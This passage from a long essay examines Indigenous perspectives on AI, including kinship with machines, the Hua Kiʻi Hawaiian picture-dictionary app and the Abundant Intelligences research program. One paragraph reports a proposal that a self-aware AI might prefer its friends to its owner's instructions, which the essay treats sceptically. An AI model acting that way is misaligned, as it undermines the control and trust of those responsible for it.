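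Lewis takes kinship more literally in *Quartet*, a set of poems with an explanatory note. He imagines a Hawaiian child who grows up with three AIs and wears them as jewellery made from kukui nuts. The first, AKO-akamai, is founded on love of the land, responsibility and family. It assumes abundance, and its first duty is to preserve that abundance for later generations. The second, Aanissin, is modelled on the Blackfoot language, in which events come before objects, and it perceives past, present and future as one whole. The third is Heʻe, the octopus, with eight largely independent parts and a centre that makes suggestions to them.

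The three work in sequence. Aanissin looks across time, Heʻe filters what it finds into a form AKO-akamai can understand, and AKO-akamai tests that against land and family before suggesting an action to the child. As the child and the AIs grow up together, each AI becomes different from others of its type. New AIs get access to the experience of earlier ones, so every AI has a genealogy, as the child does. Developers could borrow part of this without any belief about kinship, because Lewis keeps different peoples' values in separate systems with a translator between them instead of fitting them into a single model. But no parent or elder joins the conversation he describes, and he doesn't mention what the child owes the AIs or who repairs them. The participants who objected to holographic aunties would probably have objected to this as well.

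Scott Benesiinaabandan's *Gwiizens, the Old Lady and the Octopus Bag Device* is built on his memory of a story he read in 2001 in the University of Winnipeg's rare book room and could never find again. A boy's village falls sick, and in the forest he meets an old woman with sharp, shining teeth and a quilled bag that holds the cure. He gets the bag if he can pin her to the ground in one of three contests, and if he fails she will eat him. He loses the first despite Frog's medicine and the second despite Wolf's scouting. Before the third he drops the knife, arrows and moccasins that his grandfather, grandmother and mother gave him, and finds he can barely recall his grandfather's face, his grandmother's voice or his mother's smell. He collapses as he reaches the old woman. When he wakes, she is gone and the bag is on his shoulders.

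The boy never wins the contest. He has run out of tricks by the time he receives the AI, which the working group calls a gift from "the great mystery". In this model, people relate chiefly to the giver, and the proper attitudes towards the device are gratitude and some fear. The things the boy gives up all came from his relatives, and the device that replaces them stores memories. This could be read as a warning about what people give up for AI, though Benesiinaabandan doesn't explain it, and the story ends before anybody tries the cure.

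The device sits in the mouth, between the molars and the cheek, and computes with the wearer's own DNA. Benesiinaabandan writes that this would remove the need for land-based resources, and because each person's DNA differs, each system would too. The idea is purely speculative, but it would do away with both the mine and the company's data centre.

### The owner behind the relative

Real AI systems have owners, and a critic would say the word "kin" hides them. A company that sells a conversational assistant would welcome customers thinking of the product as family. If it then raised the price, changed the assistant's personality or closed the service, customers would feel that this was happening to a relative.

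Lewis and colleagues anticipated part of this. One of the dinner guests wrote to Pechawis afterwards that AI had already been advanced "as exploitative, capitalist technology" and that this did not bode well if it was the route. Pechawis calls such concerns valid. He fears anonymous, very powerful AIs that work for governments and corporations and carry out large strategies based on the values that fostered genocide against Indigenous people. In their shared ending, Lewis and colleagues go further and compare Singularitarians, who believe that computers will eventually handle all the messiness of the world, with colonisers, since both set out to use the power of others for the benefit of their own tribe.

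Pechawis's first remedy is for Indigenous people to build AI themselves, in programming languages that come from their own cultures. He concedes that this would produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI, because Indigenous people are about 5 per cent of the population in Canada and 2 per cent in the United States. His second remedy is to befriend the AI that others build. A self-aware AI might be curious about people, and Cree speakers could teach it their language and perhaps invite it into ceremonies. This relies on an AI being able to prefer its friends to its owner's instructions, which is a lot to hope for and would alarm many people.

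Neither remedy deals with the ordinary case of a family that grows fond of a system somebody else controls. Kite describes the Lakota ceremony for making relatives, in which anyone who wants the relationship is supposed to give away everything they have. In a subscription, the gifts go only from the customer to the company. A community that took the ceremony seriously might therefore reserve kinship for systems it runs itself, or at least for those whose owners have given up something substantial, such as the power to switch them off.

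### Care as a limited supply

Some critics of robot kinship worry more about wasted care than about who owns the robots. Many philosophers hold that a thing has moral standing only if its life can go well or badly from its own point of view, and they see no reason to think that a chatbot's can. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson used "slaves" to mean servants that people own. She argued that people who treat robots as companions spend time and care on them that other people need, and lose track of who is responsible for what the robots do.

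Lewis and colleagues conceded in 2018 that nobody was close to building a conscious machine, but their case doesn't need one, because relationality bases duties on relationships rather than on the other party's inner qualities. This doesn't answer Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who also start from the view that people exist through their relations with others in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), but reach the opposite conclusion. They regard robots as things through which people affect one another, never as parties to the relationship, and think that debating robots' rights distracts from the harm AI does to people, such as the exploitation of badly paid workers.

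"Making Kin with the Machines" comes closest to meeting this objection when Kite refuses to separate an AI from its materials. For her, a relationship with an AI is also a relationship with the mines, so caring for the AI properly means caring for the mines. But if everything people owe an AI is really owed to the land and the miners, calling the AI kin adds nothing except perhaps motivation. If they owe it something further, such as the fulfilment Cordes describes, that will sometimes compete with the care of a river for the same money. Kite would probably answer that a new cousin doesn't halve anybody's love for the old ones. That is true of love, but less true of an elder's time, which is limited.

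### The Elder nobody wanted

Carlson and Worrell, two Indigenous scholars at Macquarie University, asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people a version of this question. They surveyed 36 people and held yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with another 22. In *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (2026), published by the university, they describe showing participants an AI-generated picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asking whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to people reconnecting with their culture. Participants bluntly asked who such an Elder would speak for and who it would answer to.

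Carlson and Worrell conclude that some things don't translate into software. Elders hold knowledge, but people trust them because of their relationships, their responsibilities and a long record of answering for what they do. An AI "can't be held accountable, can't carry obligation", and has no connection to Country, the land to which Aboriginal people belong. They connect this to experience with automated systems, especially Robodebt, the Australian government scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. *Been briefed*, a summary of the project's report by elliottbledsoe.wtf (2026), describes the participants' worry as "false relationality", meaning that AI might bypass real, reciprocal relationships while seeming to offer one. Carlson and Worrell do call AI relational, but in the sense that it alters relationships between people, institutions and Country.

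The sample is small, and the participants weren't rejecting AI as such. Many used it, and some hoped it would help with language revival or access to services. The question also concerned an Elder, about the most demanding role a person can hold, so someone could reject an AI Elder and still accept an AI skabe. This objection is still the most damaging one, because it starts from a premise of the kinship essay itself. Arista holds that duties run both ways, so if an AI can't carry an obligation, half of the relationship is missing.

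A defender of treating AI as kin could point out that taro can't answer for itself either. Hāloa feeds people, and nobody holds him to account for a poor harvest. Hawaiians love many non-human kin who give without being answerable. But taro doesn't decide who gets a loan or tell a young person what their ancestors believed. The need for accountability seems to grow with a relative's authority, which would explain why the participants reacted so strongly to an AI Elder. One of them told Carlson and Worrell that cultural authority "must always sit with mob, not technology", mob being an Aboriginal word for one's own people. A community could accept that rule and still greet a language program as *nisîmis*, the younger sibling in Goulet's example, provided that a person accountable to the community answered for what the program taught.

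## Hua Kiʻi, the app built at the second workshop

Hua Kiʻi is a web app for phones that gives the Hawaiian name of an object the user photographs. Six participants built it during the second workshop's residency between 27 and 31 May 2019, and two Hawaiian speakers were accountable for it. The app is the workshops' best evidence of what happens when people try to turn protocol into code.

The six people who built Hua Kiʻi were all Indigenous. Joel Davison, a Gadigal and Dunghutti engineer from Sydney, designed the interface. Michael Running Wolf wrote the server software, Caleb Moses assembled the dictionary, and Caroline Running Wolf managed the project. Noelani Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, a musician and graduate student who teaches at the Hawaiian-language college in Hilo, contributed their knowledge of Hawaiian. On the first day, the team discovered that all of them were already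 working to revive their own languages, so they decided to build a language tool. They considered Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne but began with Hawaiian out of respect for their hosts.

The team wanted to build *Kuanoʻo* ("thoughtful"), a headset assistant that would translate speech and tell wearers stories of the land where they stood. That was far too much for a week, so they cut it down to a picture dictionary, Hua Kiʻi. They arrived independently at a design much like that of Kupu, an existing Māori app, and took this as a sign that Indigenous communities could build such tools for themselves.

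Arista and Nāhuewai were used to other projects treating them as consultants, often to certify that a commercial product was authentically Hawaiian. This time they joined the first brainstorming session and stayed until the team filmed its demonstration video. Arista later told the University of Hawaiʻi that she was proudest of the prototyping group's work.

### From photograph to Hawaiian word

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group describes the software in enough detail to follow a picture through it:

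1. The user opens a web page and takes a photograph. The buttons are icons, so no English appears on the screen.
2. The page sends the picture to a server running MobileNet, a compact image-recognition model. Its training data came from COCO ("Common Objects in Context"), a public collection of labelled photographs. The model returns an English label from a list of up to 90 and a score for how certain the match is.
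3. The app looks up the label in a table that pairs each English word with one Hawaiian term.
4. The page displays the Hawaiian term with the picture.

The team spent an afternoon choosing the model and picked it for its short list of categories. Another model, with 1,000 categories, could identify a dog's breed but couldn't label it simply "dog", and using it would have meant finding Hawaiian words for all the breeds.

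Moses prepared the table in advance. His program searched an online dictionary at the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo for each English label, and Arista and Nāhuewai corrected the results and filled the gaps from their own knowledge. For Cheyenne, Michael Running Wolf supplied a dictionary file. spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, compared its definitions with the labels and proposed the five most likely translations of each for a person to review. Moses describes a prototype for both languages in *Documenting indigenous perspectives on AI* (2019), an article from Dragonfly, the data consultancy where he worked, but Running Wolf writes that the team finished only the Hawaiian version in time.

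### A coconut cup and a backpack

The team planned a box in which speakers could suggest a better word. Its sample entry was "ʻapu is only used for a coconut cut in half used as a vessel". COCO has categories for cups and bowls but none for coconut-shell cups, so the model would probably label a photo of an *ʻapu* "cup". The app then uses only that English word to find the Hawaiian one in its table. If the table pairs "cup" with a general Hawaiian term, the learner won't see *ʻapu*, and if it pairs "cup" with *ʻapu*, a learner who photographs a paper coffee cup gets the wrong word.

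Correcting the table can't solve this, because the model gives both cups the same label before the app looks up a Hawaiian word. The suggestion box would record a speaker's objection but wouldn't change that label. The app needs a new category trained on pictures of *ʻapu* and of other cups. Running Wolf says each new object requires hundreds of pictures, and the team had no such collection.

"Backpack" caused the opposite problem because it has several Hawaiian translations. Arista and Nāhuewai couldn't agree on one, so they asked on social media. Arista, Davison and colleagues report 20 people's answers in *How to Build-Your-Own Practical A.I. Tools for Language Maintenance*, the slides for a 2021 workshop. The respondents gave five terms or pairs of variants, none mentioned more than six times, and one respondent, a teacher, said a student had coined one of them. Speakers from Maui and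 Hawaiʻi island tended to prefer different words from speakers on Oʻahu and Kauaʻi. Arista regards that difference as knowledge worth keeping, but a table with one Hawaiian term per label can't record it.

The list of labels also reflects what its compilers found common. It includes skis, which would need a new Hawaiian word, and fire hydrants, which are *paipu kinai ahi* in Hawaiian. Its foods include broccoli and pizza but not taro, which Hawaiians regard as their elder brother. The team called the result "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian".

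Image models have improved so much since 2019 that a current one could probably tell a coconut shell from a paper cup, but someone would still have to decide which Hawaiian word is right on each island.

### Hawaiian on the page

In an essay for the position paper *Indigenizing AI*, Arista explains how she would decide. By one estimate, fewer than 300 native speakers of Hawaiian remain, and people who learned the language in immersion schools use it markedly differently from the elders who taught her twenty years earlier. So elders alone can't check every word, and the schools' usage may not match what the ancestors meant.

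Arista's answer is the archive of Hawaiian-language texts. Hawaiians took up writing and print in the nineteenth century and used them to record chants, prayers, genealogies and histories previously kept by memory. They left the largest body of text in any Indigenous language of North America. Arista therefore treats print as a continuation of oral tradition, in which remembered words still carry the *mana* of those who spoke them, even after publication. A trained reader can still learn from the dead. The old method of learning was to listen, repeat, and retain the words "in the guts".

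The dictionary behind an app therefore matters a lot. The slides list Hawaiian dictionaries and vocabularies from 1836 to 2003, the earliest by the American missionary Lorrin Andrews. Arista points out that no Hawaiian dictionary explains Hawaiian words in Hawaiian, so learners always reach them through another language. She admires Mary Kawena Pukui, the Hawaiian scholar behind the standard modern dictionary, who said that a person with perfect grammar and a large vocabulary still had more to learn if he missed "words sweetly spoken and sourly meant". Arista would like to extend Pukui's work into a lexicon that keeps such shades of meaning and is organised on Hawaiian principles.

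Hua Kiʻi is a very small step towards that. It teaches single nouns, without the chants, stories or insults that give a word its connotations. The archive is also limited, since it favours people who wrote and whatever printers thought worth publishing.

The essay also qualifies the team's pride in being all-Indigenous. Arista hopes that locating authority in "the Native body", rather than in expertise, will be a passing fad. Davison, Moses and the Running Wolfs understood the project's purpose without explanation, which saved time, but they relied on Arista and Nāhuewai for the Hawaiian. Arista had co-written the proposal to make kin with machines, but she writes that it would be remiss to pursue this while neglecting relations among Hawaiians. She thinks the most pressing need is good relations between engineers and knowledge keepers, and eventually institutions that train people to be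 both.

### How much protocol reached the code

Protocol determined which language came first, who took part in decisions, and how the team named the app. *Hua* is short for a Hawaiian term for "word" and also means fruit or seed, while *kiʻi* means an image, or to fetch or pluck. Beginners read the name as "word picture", and more fluent speakers also understand it as a ripe fruit that will fall and go to waste if nobody picks it.

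Less of the protocol got into the software. The icons, the corrected table and the planned suggestion box were meant to keep learners in Hawaiian and give speakers control of the words. But the program has no rule about who may learn a term, or when, and it hardly needs one for the names of household objects. A non-Indigenous company that hired two equally good Hawaiian speakers could have written nearly the same code, though its word for "backpack" might have been worse and its menu might have been in English.

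The team never finished the feature that most resembled a protocol. Hua Kiʻi was to use the phone's location to offer the language of the people whose land the user was on, as a form of respect to them. This requires a map with boundaries. The team admitted that in many places no machine-readable map exists, and that in others territories overlap and people dispute whose land it is. Visitors can acknowledge two peoples without taking a side in the dispute. An app could list both languages, but a programmer would still have to decide which peoples to include and where each area ends, and publish the answer, when the protocol leaves that question to the peoples themselves.

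### A visitor to the Queendom

Michael Running Wolf imagined the finished assistant in a comic short story, *Dreams of Kuanoʻo*. A retired American marketing executive who was once stationed in Hawaiʻi with the US Army flies back to see his old bar. Hawaiʻi is now an independent Queendom, and the tiki bars in Waikīkī have a ten-hour queue. Visitors must wear a headset that charges them for every five seconds of English they speak in public. They can speak it free of charge only in "free speech zones", where entry costs as much as about two minutes of English at the man's rate.

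Kuanoʻo, the AI guide, takes over his headset. She checks his driving record and credit history, finds his name in an oil-smuggling case, and doubles his rate because of his "civility risk". He calls her a con woman, and his "friendliness score" drops to 3.32. The Queendom will deport him if it falls below 3.3. She apologises to the other passengers on his behalf, then monitors his brain activity and heart rate during a compulsory history lesson, which will end in a test. He can complain, but he must pay by the minute, and all the operators speak Hawaiian.

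The story is fair enough as satire. After the overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom, an 1896 law made English the language of instruction in schools, and the visitor experiences a mild version of such a rule. He also chose to come, and many countries make visitors follow local rules. A compulsory lesson on how the United States annexed the islands seems a small thing to ask of someone who came for the beach.

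The scoring is harder to defend. A community that keeps its recordings out of a training set is withholding something of its own, whereas Kuanoʻo takes the visitor's data, including his finances and his pulse, and uses it to decide how he may live while he is there. He consented through a licence agreement "on file", much like those technology companies use. The Queendom could have protected Hawaiian with the language fee alone, or with signs and schools. The seven guidelines would not obviously have stopped it from scoring visitors as well, since they make a system accountable to the community it serves and offer little to people it only evaluates.

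The language rule is also badly aimed. A Japanese couple on the same flight whistle in a language that a game's AI invented, and nobody charges them. The fee penalises people for speaking the coloniser's language but doesn't protect Hawaiian from a newer product that might spread faster. Running Wolf doesn't mention whether residents pay. If they did, many Hawaiians would have to pay, because most of them, Arista writes, can't learn the language at home.

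It isn't clear how much of this Running Wolf would want. In his story, the best joke against Kuanoʻo comes from her duller colleague, the headset's standard guide. When she boasts that nobody has complained about her interruptions in five years, the guide replies that people are scared of her. But the essay that follows the story treats Kuanoʻo as a goal "within reach" and urges communities to start collecting data, without returning to the scores.

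### Few users, later projects

Nobody appears to have published a test of Hua Kiʻi with learners, or even a count of how often it gave the right word. Moses called the prototype basic and said it showed the idea would work. It did show that the software could work, but not that it could help people learn Hawaiian. The 20 people who answered the question about backpacks were judging a word, not the app. A few Hawaiian speakers could easily have checked the app's answers for a hundred photographs taken around their homes.

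The Brazilian project of Pinhanez and colleagues did have regular users, in its school workshops. Its engineers also borrowed a foreign model, a German–English translator, but they retrained it on Indigenous dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales. The model itself learned the Indigenous language, whereas Hua Kiʻi adds Hawaiian only after its model has run.

The makers released the app's code as *Hua Ki'i static website version for ICLDC 2021*, prepared for a conference on language documentation. Anyone can copy the app and replace the Hawaiian words with their own, and a beginner could do this in an afternoon. But each copy keeps the same English categories, and whoever makes it can publish a word list that no knowledge keeper has read.

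The app seems to have gone no further, although most of its makers have continued in related work. Arista directs the Indigenous Studies program at McGill University and wants to use machine learning to organise Hawaiian sources by traditional methods (McGill University, *Noelani Arista*). Moses is a doctoral student at McGill (Dragonfly, *Caleb Moses*). Davison has worked for the software consultancy Thoughtworks and taught Gadigal classes in Sydney (ACMI, *Joel Davison*). In May 2026 Mila, the Montreal AI institute, named Caroline Running Wolf to an Indigenous advisory circle it had set up with CIFAR, the workshops' main funder (Mila, 2026).

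She and Michael Running Wolf also work on First Languages AI Reality, which tackles the shortage of data that held up Hua Kiʻi. A speech recogniser for a new language normally needs hundreds of hours of recordings, and some languages have barely a dozen speakers left. Mila's *First Languages AI Reality* describes a method meant to work with far less data, starting with a set of North American languages. The project promises to share its tools openly and to respect each community's control of its data. The shortage is less severe for Hawaiian. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025) reports that a February reading competition supplied most of the recordings for Lauleo, an app Te Hiku Media developed with Hawaiian language organisations.

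Running Wolf told ILR Today (2026) that there is "a huge interest" in getting access to Indigenous data because language models haven't yet "poisoned" it with their own output.

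## Abundant Intelligences, 2023 to 2029

Lewis and Whaanga began Abundant Intelligences in March 2023. It is a much larger project than Hua Kiʻi, whose makers could correct the Hawaiian words in their table but not the English categories of the underlying model. Members of Abundant Intelligences want to change the underlying technology by designing AI from Indigenous knowledge systems, the bodies of knowledge that particular peoples have built up and tested in particular places.

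The Canadian government awarded the program more than $22 million over six years, according to the New Frontiers in Research Fund's *Indigenous-Led AI*. *Making space for Indigenous AI*, in the Kahnawake Mohawk community's newspaper The Eastern Door, gives almost $23 million. In April 2023, Ordonio's Hawaiian radio report *UH gets $17M to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge* said a University of Hawaiʻi team was getting $17 million, without naming the currency. That figure is almost certainly the whole grant in American dollars, since US$17 million was worth about C$23 million that month. The university receives only part of the grant, according to MeriTalk SLG, a trade publication on government technology. The grant is nearly 300 times as large as the CIFAR grant for the Honolulu workshops, which was worth at most C$80,000. The program also has a partnership grant from Canada's Social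 Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

### The idea of intelligence that AI inherited

Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) make the case for the program in *Abundant intelligences*. The article presents work from the team's successful grant application, so it contains a proposal and no results. The three claim that AI research has an epistemology problem, not an ethics problem. They think better data and stricter rules would not be enough to fix biased systems, because the trouble starts earlier, when engineers decide what counts as knowledge and as intelligent behaviour.

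According to this account, engineers tend to assume that the user is an individual who puts her own well-being first. They treat culture as a by-product, separate text from its context, and accept only instrumental reasoning as a source of useful knowledge. Lewis told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that in all the team's cultures, a rational agent that pursued goals for its own benefit would seem selfish and foolish, and therefore not intelligent.

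The main example is a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

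Lewis and colleagues agree with the definition that intelligence shows in what happens between an agent and its surroundings. They object that it still puts the agent first and treats it as separate, as if it had no family, language or territory before the test began. The formula supports their objection, since other beings appear in it only as parts of the environment and everything that matters reaches the agent as one number, the reward.

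But an environment can give reward for anything, including a river becoming healthier. The definition therefore doesn't exclude the values that Lewis and colleagues care about. Whoever decides what earns the reward decides whether those values count, and in practice that is usually an engineer or a company. An objection to their having that power is narrower than the one Lewis and colleagues make, and easier to defend.

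Lewis and colleagues also examine the definition's origins. Legg and Hutter had quoted a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, which defined intelligence as a general ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn. The same statement claimed that IQ scores cluster higher for some racial groups than for others. Of the 131 researchers Gottfredson asked to sign it, 52 did, 48 refused and 31 never answered. Lewis and colleagues report that only ten of the signatories could count as experts on measuring intelligence. Twenty had taken money from the Pioneer Fund, the main source of funding for studies meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior. Lewis and colleagues conclude that Legg and Hutter's idea of intelligence relies heavily on a belief in racial hierarchy.

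That goes too far. The formula contains no IQ scores and ranks no human groups, and Legg and Hutter wrote that they did not entirely agree with Gottfredson. A definition can also be sound even if its author held ugly views. The history is better evidence for the philosopher Stephen Cave's point, cited by Lewis and colleagues, that colonisers used the idea of intelligence to justify destroying peoples they judged inferior. Descendants of those peoples have good reason to ask who is designing the next measure of intelligence.

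### Scarcity and abundance

Lewis and colleagues use *abundance* to mean practices of regeneration (leaving more for later generations than one takes), generosity and reciprocity. They contrast these with a scarcity mindset that drives extraction and exploitation, and they think current AI reflects that mindset. They support this link more with citations than with argument. It doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence alone, since an agent can have the goal of restoring a forest.

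Their case is stronger on farming. They say Western decision tools for agriculture concentrate on extractive productivity. A farmer who asks such a tool what to plant gets advice about the harvest, and that advice accounts for the state of the soil in thirty years only if somebody has included it in the model.

Part of the critique is out of date. Lewis and colleagues quote an article from 2000 to show that computers handle context badly, and they ask whether people want to live in computational worlds "incompetent with regard to emotion, sociability, and embodiment". Today's language models talk fluently about feelings and social situations, so "incompetent" is too strong, at least for conversation. But their fluency comes mostly from texts in a few widely written languages, and Lewis and colleagues would still ask whose social world the models have learned.

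The alternative is less developed than the critique. Lewis and colleagues treat intelligence as something that a community establishes together, and they look for knowledge in songs, stories and dances as well as texts. They quote Little Bear, the Blackfoot philosopher, who compared the human brain to a radio fixed on one station while animals, rocks and trees broadcast on others. None of this is precise enough to measure or build, and they do not claim that it is. They set the program the task of producing something that is.

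They also take a position on whether to do without AI, a question the Honolulu themes left out. Lewis told The Eastern Door that "we're not boosters", but that AI is going to happen and ignoring it would only make it worse for Indigenous people. He would rather his colleagues built their own table than fought for a place at someone else's. His argument is a good reason to take part in decisions about AI, but a weaker reason for any particular community to build it. Lewis and colleagues say they are heading in the same direction as people who call for less computing. The two groups agree about exploitation and waste, but would probably disagree over whether to train another model.

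### Three axes and six phases

The program has three lines of work, which it calls axes. Integrations looks for ways to combine Indigenous knowledge with the methods of AI researchers. Imaginaries produces shared visions of the AI that communities want, through workshops modelled on the 2019 exercise in Honolulu. Intelligences applies Indigenous perspectives to technical problems and builds prototypes. Abundant Intelligences says on its website that all three run throughout, but that Integrations gets the most attention in the first two years, Imaginaries in the next two and Intelligences in the last two. In October 2026 the program is in its fourth year, and its main period of building will start in March 2027.

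Building comes later because engineers who built first would start from existing designs and the assumptions in them. Lewis and colleagues also think that people from such different backgrounds need a long time together before they can trust one another's aims. Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team had spent most of a year early in the project "putting the plumbing in place", meaning hiring staff and writing policies. He called scaling up one of the hardest things he had done.

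Within a project, the method has six phases, which may overlap: understand, imagine, formalise, develop, implement and integrate. On a hypothetical farm in Hawaiʻi, for example, a family judges when a field needs rest by which plants come back, and by a song that names the places where water collects. Researchers first listen to the family. Together they imagine a tool to help with the land, perhaps by warning when a field needs rest. They then turn the plants, places and resting periods into records, and the family decides whether the song can be included. Engineers combine the records with laboratory measurements of the soil to build a model. The family compares the model's advice with their own judgement on a few fields and sends back corrections. Finally, the tool becomes part of the farm's routine, and younger members of the family learn to run it.

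The project is most likely to fail when it formalises the knowledge. Lewis and colleagues write that Indigenous knowledge keeps the complexity of lived experience, whereas science works towards simple universal principles. A database needs that simplification. It could easily hold the names of the wet places, but not the occasions for singing the song, the ancestors it honours or the people who may sing it. The tool could then give good advice about water while the family's children stopped learning the song.

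Lewis and colleagues call this their most significant risk. They say combining the two kinds of knowledge may prove too difficult, or unsuited to changing AI in the way they hope. They think trying is still worthwhile because it would show where the limits are. That is a respectable answer, but they don't specify what result would persuade them that they had reached a limit. A failed prototype could always mean that the team needed more time or better listening.

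The program aims to bring computing into Indigenous knowledge systems and to use what it learns to improve AI for everyone. The second aim creates another difficulty, because it requires knowledge to leave the community. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2022 article as an example of research that took knowledge from communities for the benefit of science and commerce. The article drew on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language, to design a language for guiding swarms of machines. Yet the Intelligences axis is looking for something very close to this, an Indigenous language that improves a technical system. The difference has to lie in who gave permission, who benefits and who can stop the work, so the program's agreements with communities matter as much as its ideas about intelligence.

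### The pods

Local research groups called *pods* do most of the program's work. Each belongs to an Indigenous-centred laboratory and works with particular communities. Three pods founded the network, and Kite's pod at Bard College had joined by 2024. The program hoped to eventually have at least six.

| Pod | Home | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee–Niitsitapi | University of Lethbridge in Alberta and Western University in Ontario | Bringing Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories, songs and poems into how AI systems understand the world, and using the results in virtual environments |
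| Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina | University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu | Tools for looking after soil, which draw on Hawaiian practice and soil science |
| Aotearoa | Wellington and Palmerston North | AI that reflects Māori ideas of language, health and kinship |
| Wíhaŋble S'a ("Dreamer") | Bard College, New York | Wearable devices and art, which draw on Lakota symbols, songs and dreams |

A pod doesn't start from a blank page. Before the grant began, the team had identified areas that interested both mainstream AI researchers and the communities involved. Lewis and colleagues list five:

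- language
- storytelling
- care for the environment
- systems in which several agents interact
- models of how people learn from their social surroundings

Local people and existing work shape the choice within these areas. The Hawaiʻi pod took up soil because its members were already combining Hawaiian land practice with computing, and because scholars of Hawaiʻi saw soil as a way to develop Arista's idea of ʻĀIna. Kamuela Enos, a grant co-applicant at the University of Hawaiʻi, told Ordonio that people should be free to dream about adapting new things for their community's well-being, and accountable for the problems those things bring.

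Formally, a pod answers to several parties. The laboratory at Lethbridge and Western has both a Blackfoot and a Haudenosaunee advisory board, and Lewis and colleagues mention such boards only for that pod. They also plan "cultural property agreements", under which communities keep the rights to their knowledge, benefit directly from its use and share executive decisions about it. The research councils list the grants under Lewis's name at Concordia. Sharing decisions with a university gives a community more power than consultation does, but less than the sole control that the Honolulu guideline on data sovereignty asked for. Lewis told The Eastern Door that it is easy for researchers to say they will collaborate with an Indigenous community "and then not actually do it".

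For data, the program relies on the CARE principles and OCAP, a Canadian framework for ownership, control, access and possession. Open Canada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* explains that OCAP belongs to First Nations. It doesn't replace the laws of Inuit or Métis people, and First Nations apply it in different ways. Hawaiians, Māori and Lakota in the United States would therefore be borrowing a rule from elsewhere. OCAP works as a minimum if each pod then writes its own terms. Those terms should cover training in particular because, as Open Canada points out, a person who agreed to a recording for a language archive has not agreed to its use in an AI system.

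### Aotearoa and Te Hiku Media

In 2024, *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, by Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues, introduced the Aotearoa pod to an international audience of digital artists. Ten people lead the pod, including Whaanga, the designer Johnson Witehira and Linda Tuhiwai Smith, whose writing on research and colonialism is a foundation of the program. Four of the ten were in Honolulu in 2019, including Cheung, the neuroscientist who had questioned the spending on AI. Another leader, Rangi Mātāmua, had asked whether AI might be a new coloniser.

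The pod develops its questions in *wānanga*, intensive discussions that team members hold at *marae*, the communal meeting places of Māori tribes. The pod's central idea is the *hapū*, or kinship group. Whaanga told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that the pod wants to use AI to explore how the hapū is central to creative work, language, culture and well-being. The pod's leaders also want AI tools to take account of *whakapapa*, or genealogical connection, when they analyse Māori data.

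A health app for an individual needs one person's consent. If the hapū is the user, designers have to settle which relatives may see a diagnosis, who may refuse on behalf of a child, and whether a family can withdraw a dead grandmother's records. Software companies seldom face such questions, and a discussion at a marae is a reasonable way to answer them. Discussions at different marae would produce different answers, so the pod would have to build something that each hapū could set up for itself.

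On 15 November 2024, Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, a Māori institution of higher education where Smith works with the ceremonial expert Pou Temara, held a public discussion on AI, language and power. The discussion probably coincided with the program's second annual meeting, for which members spent about two weeks travelling from the north of New Zealand to the far south.

Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster that had collected some 300 hours of Māori speech under its own licence, is also part of the pod. Jones and Mahelona, who were already working on its speech recogniser when they came to Honolulu, are among the ten leaders. The program's website lists Te Hiku as a co-host, but both Lewis and colleagues and Whaanga and colleagues say only that it supports the pod. The difference matters for credit, because Te Hiku's recogniser is the clearest example of community-controlled AI connected to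 the program, and work on it began at least four years before the grant. The recogniser belongs to the broadcaster and the people who gave their voices. The program gained their experience, but nobody has published an account of what the program has added to the recogniser.

Te Hiku also started with a language to look after, listeners who would donate their voices, and an obvious use for software that turns Māori speech into text. The grant team started with a theory about intelligence and areas of research, so it has to find the uses with its communities. The program's listening phase is meant to make up for this and may well succeed, but Te Hiku could rely on relationships it already had as a local broadcaster.

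Lewis and colleagues expect Indigenous ideas to produce different kinds of machine as well as different owners. The recogniser does not test this larger claim of the program either, because it is distinguished by who controls the recordings and the tool, and a community can have that control with ordinary software. If the pod built a tool around the hapū that neither Te Hiku nor a commercial firm would have thought of, that would be some evidence for the claim.

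### The gathering at Mila

In July 2026 the program held a two-day Indigenous AI Gathering in Montreal with its partner, the AI institute Mila. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, published by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, describes three of the prototypes shown there. Landlens uses public data to analyse the cumulative effects of land developments. SAI Cheese is for preventive dental care and stores health data locally. Portage helps schoolteachers with material drawn from cultural knowledge, and anyone who adds data must first complete a data-governance step. According to BetaKit, the teams designed the tools to run within the communities they serve, with no data leaving the local network.

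These prototypes came from Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, a seven-week course at Mila that teaches machine learning to Indigenous students, rather than from the pods. Their makers took a more practical view than the 2024 article, in which Lewis and colleagues ask for a new idea of intelligence. A dental app that keeps its records at home changes who holds the data, but it may use a conventional model. The course's short length probably explains much of the difference, since seven weeks is too little time to rethink intelligence, and a community with poor access to dentists may not want to wait.

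Running a tool locally protects the data it collects from its users, but Landlens depends on public records, and Canadian governments have long used data to watch and exploit Indigenous people. A community could fully control its copy of Landlens without having had any say over what officials recorded about its land.

Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist at Arizona State University, told the gathering that companies in health research tend to use data from Indigenous communities to develop a treatment, then sell it at a price those communities can't afford. She wanted samples to stay on ancestral land, community members to set the research questions, and researchers to make community benefit the goal of the design from the start.

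### Six promised outcomes

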